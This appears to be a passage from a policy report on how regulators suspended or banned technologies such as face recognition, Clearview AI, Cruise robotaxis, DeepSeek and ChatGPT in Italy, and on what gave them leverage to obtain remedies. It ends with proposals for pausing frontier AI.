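Officials most often cited crime as their reason for lifting the bans. Supporters in Virginia pointed to a serial killer and a murder at a cash machine. New Orleans had the highest murder rate in the country halfway through 2022, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). A rise in murders shows that the police need help, but not that face recognition provides it. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the New Orleans police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that the technology would reduce violence.

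Officials also seem to have cited crime figures only when they supported face recognition. By May 2025, violent crime in New Orleans was at a historic low, and officials asking for more powerful face recognition cited recent attacks instead. An independent report on the worst attack, which killed 14 people on Bourbon Street, recommended several new police tools but no form of face recognition.

Party control only partly explains the reversals. Republicans won Virginia's House of Delegates between the two votes, but a Democrat, Scott Surovell, sponsored the repeal in the Senate, where 16 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted for it. In New Orleans, the ban's main author, Williams, had left to become district attorney, but his departure accounts for only one vote.

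There was little new evidence about accuracy. A retired police major told Virginia lawmakers that his region had used the technology in thousands of cases with "no misidentifications or negative outcomes". His account is some evidence, but police count only the mistakes they discover, and no outside body had checked the cases. None of the three places is known to have officially found, before changing its rule, that the technology had become safe enough.

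New safeguards were the clearest change in Virginia. In New Orleans, the council and the police wrote most of their safeguards after the vote to lift the ban.

### Correction or retreat?

Defenders of these changes say that lawmakers hurriedly banned too much, then replaced the bans with regulated use. This is convincing for Vermont, where the moratorium had covered software for examining evidence the police already held. It is fairly convincing for Virginia too. Under the ban, the State Police could use face recognition without any specific rules, which Surovell described as "wide open, except for the Constitution". The 2022 law allowed more use by local police but put limits on the State Police.

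Critics reply that nobody had to show the technology was safe before the police got it back. In New Orleans, the ACLU of Louisiana warned in July 2022 that the ordinance relied on the police to write and follow their own rules, and that the public might never know if they didn't. The live alerts began within a year and did not appear in the official reports for two years. In *Project Dystopia*, Agaro (2025) argues that the city should have brought back the 2020 ban instead of considering whether to legalise what the police had done.

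The critics have the stronger argument about New Orleans. Virginia's rules may well have worked better, but its annual reports come from the police departments themselves, and the New Orleans reports also looked complete until reporters compared them with other records.

### What would make a reversal visible

New Orleans came close to having published criteria for lifting its ban. In the 2020 debate, some council members wanted to delay the ban while the police wrote a policy. Williams and a colleague, Helena Moreno, answered that the council should ban the technology until there was a comprehensive policy or the technology became more reliable and less biased. If the ordinance had included those criteria and required a written finding on them, the council of 2022 would have had to publish its evidence or vote openly to drop them. This would have shown residents whether the technology had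 improved or the council had changed its mind about the risk. It would not have prevented the reversal, because a council can always repeal its own criteria.

Usage logs worked for searches that went through the official procedure. After about a year, Politico journalists used them to conclude that the searches had achieved little and had mostly targeted Black people, according to Thompson's *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data*. But the logs recorded only requests made on the department's own form, and an alert on an officer's phone required no form. A better rule would make officers record any face recognition match they act on, whoever produced it. The reports could also go to the public, not just to a committee chair. The council required public reporting for police drones in August 2026, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*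 (2026).

Officers avoiding a rule may leave the log blank, so someone outside the department has to compare the log with other evidence. The department's 2022 policy provided only for an internal audit. The Post's reporters found the alerts by checking arrest reports and court files against Project NOLA's Facebook posts, and an outside auditor could do the same every year.

An auditor would still need access to the watch list and the record of alerts, which belong to Project NOLA, a private group. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, told the Post that the group does not have to share information about its matches, even when a defendant needs it in court. The council could forbid officers to act on matches from any network that refuses an audit. It would also have to define "use" to include sending someone a photograph and asking who it is.

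## When the company leaves instead of complying

Unlike a police department, which has to work around a ban it dislikes, a company can also leave the regulator's territory. Leaving stops the suspended activity there, but the company may not have carried out the demanded remedies. Nobody has decided that the product is now acceptable, and the company may be able to return unless the regulator has also banned the product.

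A company that leaves one country but carries on elsewhere keeps its product, staff and data, so it could still carry out most remedies if it chose to. If it closes the business instead, there may soon be nobody left to carry them out. Other companies deny that the regulator has authority over them, usually because they have no office or customers in the country. This argument does not itself end a suspension, and a company can make it while people in the country go on using its product, as DeepSeek did in Italy. A company can also make it after withdrawing. The face recognition company Clearview AI stopped serving Canada in July 2020 and argued that autumn that Canadian privacy law did not apply to it.

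### Clearview leaves Canada but keeps the photographs

Clearview, a US company, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to the police. Its software collects photographs from public web pages, including social media, and converts each face into a set of numbers for comparison. A client who uploads a picture of someone gets back similar faces, with links to the source pages. Clearview does not ask the people in the photographs for consent.

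In February 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began a joint investigation of Clearview AI. The company told them that police forces and other organisations across Canada had opened 48 accounts, many of them free trials, and run thousands of searches, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). In March Clearview cut off every Canadian user except the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. On 6 July it told the commissioners that it would stop offering its service in Canada and suspend the RCMP contract indefinitely.

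Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers but kept its photographs of Canadians and continued to collect more. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020) described both the retention and the collection as still under investigation.

Clearview then tried to use its absence to bargain with the commissioners. In November 2020 it said it was "prepared to consider" staying away for two more years while they wrote guidance on face recognition. It suggested that they suspend their investigation in the meantime and not publish their final report, and it offered to try to limit its collection of images it could identify as Canadian. If the commissioners had agreed, Clearview could have returned two years later with no finding against it.

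The commissioners refused, and their February 2021 report recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting and using images of people there, and delete the ones it had. In May, Clearview offered to stay out of Canada for another eighteen months. If it returned after that, it would provide a record of its clients' searches and require each client to have a face recognition policy. *Order P21-08*, from the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC, observed that Clearview seemed to be contemplating a return and that these changes would not address the collection of people's images without their consent.

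### Could Clearview delete Canadians' images?

Clearview said that deletion was impossible, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it is Canadian or was in Canada at the time. But it had already taken steps to exclude people from one US state. When Illinois residents sued it in 2020, it told the court that it had:

- blocked clients from searching photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois;
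- stopped analysing faces from servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses;
- begun setting up a way for people to opt out.

In September 2021 British Columbia's commissioner, Michael McEvoy, asked why Clearview could not do for his province what it had done for Illinois. The company replied that the Illinois measures relied on "very rough proxies" and that what the Canadian commissioners wanted "simply cannot be done". McEvoy concluded that Clearview could comply but would not.

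Clearview was probably right that it could not find every Canadian. A photograph of someone from Vancouver that had no location data and was stored on a server in California would get past all the automatic filters Clearview used for Illinois. To do much better, the company might have to find out where the people in its database live, which would intrude on them further. But this doesn't explain why it could not remove the images its existing filters would catch. The Illinois measures were also weaker than the commissioners wanted, because they blocked images from searches without deleting them. If Clearview had copied them exactly for British Columbia, it would have limited its collection and use of images but left the demand for deletion largely unmet.

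In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners made the recommendations binding. The federal commissioner had no power to do so and could only have gone to the Federal Court. McEvoy ordered Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting British Columbians' images and delete those it had, applying at least the Illinois safeguards, and to send written evidence by 25 January 2022. Quebec gave Clearview 90 days to destroy the numerical descriptions of faces it had created without consent, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques de reconnaissance*. Clearview challenged all three orders in court.

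### The courts on leaving

Clearview argued that a province can regulate a company only while the company is active there. Otherwise, it said, a business that had once offered a free trial in British Columbia would be permanently subject to the province's privacy law, and could not respond to unwelcome rules by leaving. After losing in British Columbia's Supreme Court in December 2024, Clearview took this argument to the Court of Appeal, which unanimously rejected it on 18 February 2026.

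*Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026) treats the periods before and after Clearview's exit separately. Clearview marketed its service in British Columbia until July 2020, and a regulator can still issue orders over what a company did in the province after the company leaves, including orders about its future conduct. Iyer cited a securities case in which Quebec's regulator sought five-year bans against people who had already stopped doing business in Quebec.

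After July 2020, Clearview had no clients in British Columbia but kept collecting images of its residents' faces. Clearview called this incidental because its software collects images regardless of where people are. The judge replied that the business depends on collecting faces from everywhere, and that Clearview itself said it could not exclude British Columbia. Clearview had used that claim to resist the demand for deletion, but it helped establish that the province had authority over the company.

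Clearview also warned that, on this reasoning, collecting one photograph of one British Columbian would subject a company anywhere in the world to the province's law. Iyer replied that the case concerned systematic collection by a company whose database had grown from three billion to 30 billion images by 2023. That reply is fair in Clearview's case, but it doesn't settle how much a smaller company could collect before the law applied.

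The court also upheld the ban on offering the service in British Columbia, which Clearview considered unnecessary because it had already withdrawn. The judge found that, on the evidence before the commissioner, the withdrawal was "temporary, not permanent", and that its timing suggested the investigation had caused it.

Courts in the other two provinces agreed that local law applied. Alberta's Court of King's Bench upheld the order there in May 2025 but found fault with parts of the province's privacy act, according to Miller Thomson's *Recent decision marks a new era for Alberta's privacy laws*. Alberta's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 4 December 2026. The Court of Quebec had ruled against the company earlier that year, according to Mach's *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (2026). Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission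 to appeal in the British Columbia case, and its application was still pending in early June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

The commissioners have won almost every argument in court, but Clearview is not known to have deleted Canadians' images. Iyer called the order enforceable, meaning that "best efforts" was precise enough to be a lawful instruction, but a Canadian commissioner may still find it hard to make a company with no Canadian business comply. Clearview has also resisted deletion in Britain. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company told the Court of Appeal in October 2026 that a deletion order could end its business. When it left Canada, it lost only one paying customer, the RCMP.

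### The end of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer them to the public. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which Cruise disputed.

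The suspension had no set duration, so it would continue if nobody acted. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do before applying to have the permits reinstated, and said it would approve an application only once the agency was satisfied. Cruise kept a separate permit to test with a human driver ready to take over, so it could still work on its software in California during the suspension.

In response, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States within days, recalled 950 cars to change how their software behaved after a collision, and replaced its chief executive. An outside law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators in a report that Cruise published in January 2024. During 2024 the company returned to roads in Arizona and Texas with human drivers, and in September it announced a similar return to the San Francisco area.

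Cruise never got its driverless permits back. On 10 December 2024 its owner, General Motors, said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. It moved some of the technical staff to its work on driver assistance for private cars and laid off about half of Cruise's remaining employees in February 2025.

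It is hard to say how far the suspension caused the closure. It probably brought the decision forward, but General Motors might have given up on Cruise eventually anyway. Cruise lost more than a year to the suspension while its main rival, Waymo, was expanding, and the crash had damaged Cruise's reputation. But driverless taxis were expensive to develop even for companies that regulators left alone. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable suspension.

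Cruise's exit almost fully resolved the DMV's public safety concern, since the company no longer had driverless cars on California's roads. Cruise had changed its software and management, but no California regulator ever had to decide whether those changes made its cars safe enough to run without a driver. Passengers in San Francisco lost one of two driverless taxi services. Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate there, so the suspension removed an operator the DMV considered unsafe without ending driverless taxi service in the city.

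### DeepSeek stays reachable in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and imposed its "definitive" limitation.

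The dispute is about what counts as operating in a country. The GDPR covers a company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in the European Union. After removing its app from the Italian stores, DeepSeek could argue that it was not offering anything to people in Italy. But its website still worked there, and people who had already installed the app had been sending DeepSeek their data.

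The removal made DeepSeek somewhat harder to find, but DeepSeek did not leave Italy. The Garante's order relied on the two companies to block Italian users, who could still use the web chat. DeepSeek later gave Italy's competition authority, AGCM, commitments that make sense only if Italians were going to keep using the service.

One authority was applying privacy law and the other consumer law, so they were not formally contradicting each other, though an Italian user could reasonably be confused. DeepSeek cooperated with AGCM and accepted the South Korean privacy regulator's recommendations, which fits poorly with its claim that Italian law does not apply to it.

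As of December 2026 the Garante is not known to have lifted its order, fined DeepSeek or announced the end of its investigation. The order made the app harder for new users to install. It did very little for people worried about their data, who still had no proper answer about what DeepSeek had collected or where it kept it. With or without the order, they could use DeepSeek's models through other companies. DeepSeek publishes the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so these companies can run the models on their own computers without sending users' prompts to China.

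### World's promise to stay out of Spain

The response of World, formerly called Worldcoin, to its suspension in Spain was part departure and part undertaking. The company scans people's irises to give them a digital proof that they are human, and has rewarded them with cryptocurrency. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority used an urgent procedure to order it to stop collecting data there, and stop using the data it already had, for up to three months. As the order was about to expire in June, the company made a legally binding promise not to resume in Spain until the end of the year, or until the data protection authority in Bavaria, where it had its European base, had decided the case. The promise kept the company out of Spain for longer without the Spanish authority having to prove its case first, but it didn't require a change to the product, and scanning continued in other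 countries, including Germany. It resembled Clearview's offer to the Canadian commissioners but was much more useful to the regulator, because the investigation went on. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority ordered the company to let people have their iris data deleted in line with the GDPR, and the company appealed.

### Success or loss of influence?

| Case | What the regulator got | What it did not get | Where the activity continued |
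|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Canada | An end to searches by Canadian police | Any known deletion of images | Clearview kept collecting Canadians' faces for clients abroad |
| Cruise, California | An end to Cruise's driverless taxis | A test of whether the changes had worked | Waymo's taxis, in the same city |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Removal of the app from Italian stores | An end to the processing of Italians' data | DeepSeek's own website, in Italy |
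| World, Spain | A halt to scanning and a binding promise to stay away | A change to the product before the promise ran out | World's scanning sites in other countries |

A regulator has good reasons to be content when a company leaves. Its job is to protect people in its territory, and it has no duty to keep a particular product on the market. A departure can also protect people better than a poor remedy. The Garante let Replika return with age checks that children could get past, while taking Cruise's taxis off the road removed the risk that they would hit someone. The regulator also doesn't have to test the company's changes, which matters if it has few technical staff.

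One argument that regulators lose influence when a company leaves is that some remedies need the company's cooperation. Only Clearview can delete the images on its servers, and once it had no Canadian customers, the commissioners could no longer threaten it with losing them. A company that has left has already taken the loss that might have persuaded it to comply. Regulators may also stop learning about the product. If Cruise had reapplied for its permits, the DMV could have examined its changes and perhaps used what it found to judge other companies' cars.

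How much a company's departure helps depends on whether the harm stops when the service does. Cruise's cars endangered people on the same streets, so the danger ended when the cars left. Clearview's database can harm Canadians even without clients in Canada, since a police force in another country can still search for a Canadian's face. After Clearview left in July 2020, Canadians were safer from mistaken matches by their own police, but the departure did not address the central complaint, which was their lack of control over their photographs.

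A regulator may also lose only some of its influence over a company that leaves. Clearview spent years answering the commissioners in court, and their orders may still affect it if it wants to return or if courts elsewhere follow the Canadian reasoning. But this is possible only because the commissioners refused to suspend their investigation when Clearview offered to stay away for two years. Without a finding or an order, they would have had little to enforce when that period ended.

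A departing company's promise to stay away is therefore worth accepting mainly when the case continues, as it did with World. It also helps to settle the terms of a return while the company is still dealing with the regulator. The DMV had done this before General Motors gave up, because Cruise needed its approval to put driverless cars back on the road. In British Columbia, the order forbids Clearview to offer a service built on images of residents collected without their consent, so it cannot simply wait and come back. Neither arrangement gets old data deleted, so a regulator that wants this would have to obtain the deletion, or at least a way of checking it, before the company leaves.

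## What gave regulators leverage

OpenAI changed ChatGPT within four weeks so it could return to Italy, while Clearview left the Canadian market and kept its photographs. Much of the difference is due to *leverage*, a regulator's power to obtain a remedy because refusing would hurt the company more than complying.

### A simple model

During a suspension, a company that refuses a remedy loses whatever it would have earned in that market. It has a financial reason to comply if:

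*cost of the remedy < value of the market per week × weeks it expects to be shut out*

Once the suspension ends, the company is earning again, and ignoring a remaining duty only exposes it to a possible fine. It has a financial reason to honour the duty if:

*cost of the duty < chance of enforcement × size of the fine*

Suppose a chatbot company earns €200,000 a week in profit in one country and expects that refusing the regulator's demands would keep it suspended there for 50 weeks. Refusing would then cost it €10 million. The regulator can also fine it €12 million for ignoring a later duty, but the company puts the chance of a fine at 10%, so its expected penalty is €1.2 million. These figures are invented.

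| Demand | Cost | Cost of refusing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a privacy notice and an opt-out form before returning | €0.5 million | €10 million | Complies and returns |
| Retrain the model without people's personal data before returning | €30 million | €10 million | Leaves the country |
| Run an information campaign after returning | €2 million | €1.2 million | Neglects the duty |

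This regulator would do better to make the campaign a precondition for lifting the suspension. The notice, the form and the campaign cost €2.5 million together, so the company would pay for all three in order to return. But every precondition uses up part of the same €10 million. If the regulator also required retraining, the company would leave and the regulator would get none of these remedies.

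The result also depends on how long the suspension would last and whether it could be reimposed. If it expired automatically after four weeks, refusing would cost the company only €800,000, so it would wait rather than pay for the campaign. If enforcement meant another 50 weeks offline as well as the fine, the same 10% chance would mean an expected loss of €2.2 million, and the company would have a reason to run the campaign even after coming back online.

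A company's cost of complying is the cost of the cheapest remedy the regulator will accept. An age gate that children can get past costs less than one they can't, so a regulator that doesn't test the gate will probably get the cheaper one, as the Garante did with Replika.

None of the suspended companies seems to have published what its lost market was worth, so nobody can check the model against real figures. Readers can use it to estimate whether a change in the terms would make a company more or less likely to comply, but not to predict whether a particular company will.

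### What the model leaves out

A suspension can damage a company's reputation in places the regulator doesn't control. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the United States within days, although only California had suspended its permits. But a company that expects many disputes may resist complying, to build a reputation for fighting regulators.

Other regulators may copy the first one. After Italy acted, several European authorities opened their own investigations of ChatGPT, and in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate them, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. If regulators in five more countries of the same size copied the one in the example, refusing would cost the company €60 million. Even retraining would then be worth the money if one retrained model satisfied all six regulators.

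The prospect of other regulators copying a demand can also make a company resist it. DeepSeek accepted the South Korean regulator's recommendations but told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it. *Establish, Then Escape?* notes that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. If the company admitted that the GDPR covered it in Italy, it could hardly deny this to the others. That may be why it cooperated more in Seoul than in Rome, but this is only a guess.

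A company may also fear having to extend a remedy worldwide. An opt-out form raises little concern because it costs about the same to offer in one country or thirty. Clearview had much more to fear, since its search engine becomes less useful with every face it deletes. If it had deleted British Columbians' images, other places could have asked for the same, so the company was probably considering the effect of deleting images everywhere. An information campaign would raise moderate concern because a company would have to pay for it again in each country but could keep its product as it was.

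### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the moratoria pending a law or a study, because no company could end those by complying. It also leaves out Grok's suspension in the Philippines, because the terms of its return are unclear.

| Case | What the company lost | Demands listed? | Due before or after return | Who checked before return | If nobody acted | Could the halt come back? | Result |
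|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Its service in the country | Yes | Seven before, two after | OpenAI reported | Continued | Yes; unused | Most preconditions met; campaign rejected |
| Replika, Italy | Its service in the country | Yes | Mostly before; two plans to carry out after | Luka reported | Continued | Yes; unused | Age gate that children could get past |
| Meta, Brazil | Use of Brazilians' data for training | Objections listed; Meta wrote the plan | Notices before training; other measures during it | ANPD reviewed the plan | Continued | Probably; unused | Dated commitments on notices and opt-outs |
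| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads | Yes | Policy and opt-out before; deletion after | DeepSeek reported | DeepSeek decided | Possibly; unused | New policy and opt-out; deletion unconfirmed |
| Grok, Malaysia and Indonesia | Access in each country | In general terms | Before in Malaysia; partly after in Indonesia | X reported | Continued | Yes; unused | Safeguards with no published local test |
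| World, Spain | Iris scanning in the country | Only to stop | No return during the promise | Nobody needed to | Lapsed after three months | Replaced by a binding promise | Company stayed away; product unchanged |
| Clearview, Canada | One paying customer | Yes, after it left | No return | No return | Clearview stayed away | Provincial orders restrict a return | No known deletion |
| Cruise, California | Driverless taxis in the state | Yes | Before | DMV would have | Continued | Yes, through the permit | Departure |
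| DeepSeek, Italy | App downloads | Questions only | No return | No return | Continued | Never lifted | App removed; website still reachable |

The clearest pattern is that regulators had more success demanding notices, forms or simple gates than changes to a company's data or models. OpenAI, Luka, Meta and DeepSeek all supplied or scheduled notices, forms or gates when a regulator required them. But OpenAI only partly met the demand to correct false statements, and neither Clearview nor DeepSeek has publicly shown that it deleted the data in dispute. This fits the model if changes to data or models are more burdensome for companies. The main exception is age verification, which OpenAI largely delivered even though it took more work than a form and was due after ChatGPT had returned.

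Market size explains less than the model predicts. DeepSeek did more to comply in South Korea, where it had lost only new downloads, than in Italy, a country of similar size. Meta kept all its Brazilian users and advertisers during the suspension but still wrote a detailed plan to regain the use of their data. Clearview fits the model well, because it had one Canadian customer to lose and would not delete anything to keep it, but it is a single case.

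Published demands seem to help, with exceptions. In each of the four cases where a company made or scheduled specific changes, the regulator had set out what it wanted or objected to. But Cruise and Clearview also received demands, and X announced new restrictions without a detailed public list of demands from the Southeast Asian governments. Such a list may be most useful to outsiders, who can compare it with what the company did.

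There is less evidence on the other features. Only the ChatGPT case has a public result for each of several preconditions and later duties, and one of its two later duties went fairly well. No regulator seems to have tested the main remedy before letting a product return, so cases with and without such testing can't be compared. Later tests of Replika and Grok found weak safeguards.

Most of the suspensions continued by default, so that feature can't explain why some obtained more than others. The exception was Spain's order against World, which had a fixed end. The company promised to stay out of Spain for longer when the order was about to lapse, so even a fixed-term order gave the regulator some leverage while the Bavarian case was open. No regulator reimposed a suspension, so the cases can't show whether the threat of doing so changed anyone's behaviour.

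### What Italy's ban cost its users

A suspension also puts pressure on the regulator, because the people it is protecting may want the product back. Italian programmers complained online that they had lost a tool they used every day, and some worried that Italian firms would fall behind. Several groups of economists have tried to measure the damage from the ban by comparing how activity changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same days.

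Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, published their first results while the ban was still in force. They followed about 8,200 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Their main measure was whether a user published a *release*, a finished version of a program for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop disappeared over the next three working days. There was no significant change in the broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation.

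*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper fourteen months later and reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. It found no significant effect on overall output. Users closed fewer *issues* (bug reports or requests for changes), a fall of about a third of the average rate. Less experienced users, those who had opened accounts since 2017, became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes.

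ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't recognise as faulty. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider a simpler explanation, that the chatbot was a distraction. After they corrected for testing many outcomes at once, the result for quality remained strong and the result for quantity became borderline.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for beginners. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, but did not change significantly among more experienced users. People also took up fewer new programming languages, though that result was statistically weaker.

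The two studies define beginners differently, and a few days may be too short to show how people work without a tool. The longer study is therefore better suited to measuring the effect of a four-week ban, but its estimates are averages over everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the newest programmers used it and the ban affected nobody else, those users' productivity would have had to fall by almost half to produce the estimate. That seems a lot for losing a chatbot that was four months old. The newest programmers were also still about 8% below their earlier level in the month after ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues read this as lasting disruption, but something else could also have been reducing these programmers' activity in Italy that spring.

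Researchers have also found harmful effects in finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reported that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Part of that difference may reflect fear of further regulation, since share prices depend on what investors expect. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) made a closer comparison, between Italian and foreign analysts covering the same company. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

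The ban probably did harm some users, but the best-known figure is the least reliable. In 2023, researchers reported a large drop in coding, but they later withdrew that finding in favour of the new version. Eighteen months after the withdrawal, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of how Italians use chatbots, still cited the original finding. An exaggerated estimate of harm can weaken a regulator as much as real harm if it persuades people that the ban was a mistake.

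### Getting round a block

Users who bypass a suspension reduce the company's losses, which weakens the regulator's leverage. They also keep using the product without the protection the regulator wanted for them.

Both papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky give the same estimates of how Italians reacted to the ban. On its first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index of search interest. The average rise over the week was about 21 points. In Italy, ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, hardly changed, but the number of people connecting through its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, rose by about 9%.

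The search data show that a good number of Italians looked for a way round the ban, but not how many succeeded. The researchers had no daily data on VPN use, and many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. The search data also weaken one of the checks in *Beyond Code*. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis for the first week alone to rule out distortion from VPNs, assuming that few people would have used one by then, but interest in VPNs was highest at the start.

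OpenAI made its changes even though users could get around the block with a VPN, so an imperfect block can still give a regulator leverage. The company had blocked Italian users itself and presumably lost most of them. DeepSeek's website continued to work in Italy, so users there needed no VPN. The Garante (2026) began its account of its work in 2025 with the order against DeepSeek, which had gained millions of downloads within days. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", which overlooks the website.

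### Losing jurisdiction

A company's expected penalty also falls if a court is likely to cancel the fine. When the court in Rome annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine, it also released the company from the financial guarantee that had secured payment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm observed that the regulator's procedural defeat had the same practical effect as a defeat on the merits. In the same period, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Two cases are too few to show how likely an annulment is, but a company deciding whether to honour a later duty would have noticed them.

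DeepSeek could use the Rome ruling in future because it has no office in the European Union yet. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga imagine that it opens one and gets it recognized a month before an authority issues a fine. They argue that, under the court's reasoning, that fine and every other pending fine would be invalid.

This affects fines more than suspensions. A national authority may still issue an urgent order against a company based in another EU country, but such orders don't last long. Spain's order against World could last only three months. In the example above, thirteen weeks of lost profit would come to €2.6 million, just enough to pay for the notice, the form and the campaign.

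The authority in a company's home country has more leverage. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on adults' public posts in Europe. Meta began training nearly a year later, after improving its notices and objection procedure and adding technical safeguards. In August 2024 the same authority asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Both companies kept their European users, but neither could avoid the Irish authority by claiming that another regulator had the lead.

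### Would the companies have changed anyway?

The companies might have made these changes without pressure from regulators. Cross-Border Data Forum claims that OpenAI would have made none of its changes to ChatGPT voluntarily, but offers no test of this. The timing and location of each change are better evidence. If a company made a change before the suspension, the suspension didn't cause it. If it made the change afterwards and only in the country concerned, the regulator very probably caused it. If it made the change afterwards but in every country, it could have been responding to the regulator or already planning the change.

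Italy's ban did not prompt all of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI says its opt-out form for users and its reliance on legitimate interest both predated the ban. Cross-Border Data Forum lists pressure from regulators among the reasons OpenAI set up a European office, but the judgment in Tribunale di Roma (2026) dates the Irish subsidiary to 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

Other changes came later and were local. OpenAI used its age-verification system only for people in Italy, which is hard to explain except by the Garante's order. It also admitted that it had not given non-users a way to object until after the Garante intervened. It is less clear whether the order led to the new form for refusing the use of personal data in training, because OpenAI offered the form to people throughout the EU, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. OpenAI may have already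 planned the form, or it may have wanted to satisfy the other European authorities before they issued their own bans.

The best comparison is Meta's treatment of European and Brazilian users. Meta had notified Europeans directly of its plan to train on their posts, but promised Brazilians the same notices only after the ANPD's order. It evidently knew how to send the notices and had not chosen to do so in Brazil. Similarly, Clearview built filters for Illinois while residents there were suing it, but refused to build them for British Columbia.

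The evidence that suspensions prompted companies to make changes is weakest for Grok and Cruise. X announced its restrictions on 14 January 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but a day before the Philippines announced its ban, so the Philippine ban can't have prompted them. Governments elsewhere were also objecting at the time. Cruise changed its software after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which would have been reason enough to change it without a suspension.

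A suspension may also only bring forward a change the company would have made eventually, though that can still help the people affected in the meantime a good deal. But regulators may not always need a suspension to achieve this, since Ireland obtained changes from Meta through negotiation. The authorities in Spain, Poland and France investigated ChatGPT without blocking it, which allows a rough comparison with Italy. By March 2026 none of the three had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, whereas Italy had obtained most of its preconditions within a month. This comparison makes Italy look somewhat more effective than it was, because the other three had less to demand once OpenAI had extended some of the changes to their citizens.

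## Conditions proposed for ending a pause on frontier AI

In the cases so far, regulators stopped a product, or one use of it, while its developer usually kept building better systems. A frontier pause would stop or slow that development. No government is known to have imposed one, so the only evidence is the text of the proposals. Most cover what would stop in detail and how it would restart only briefly. Finke observes that people naturally worked on the restrictions first, and that some regard the lack of agreement on how a pause would end as an obstacle to getting one at all.

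| Proposal | What would stop | When it would end | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Not stated |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | A council led by the United States and China |
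| Finke's agreement, July 2026 | Training runs above a computing limit | After five years, on conditions written in the meantime | The signatory states |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | After perhaps 60 to 90 days | Nobody, unless an agency extends it |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Models that predict text better than an agreed limit | When the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a milestone | Not stated |

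### Two public appeals

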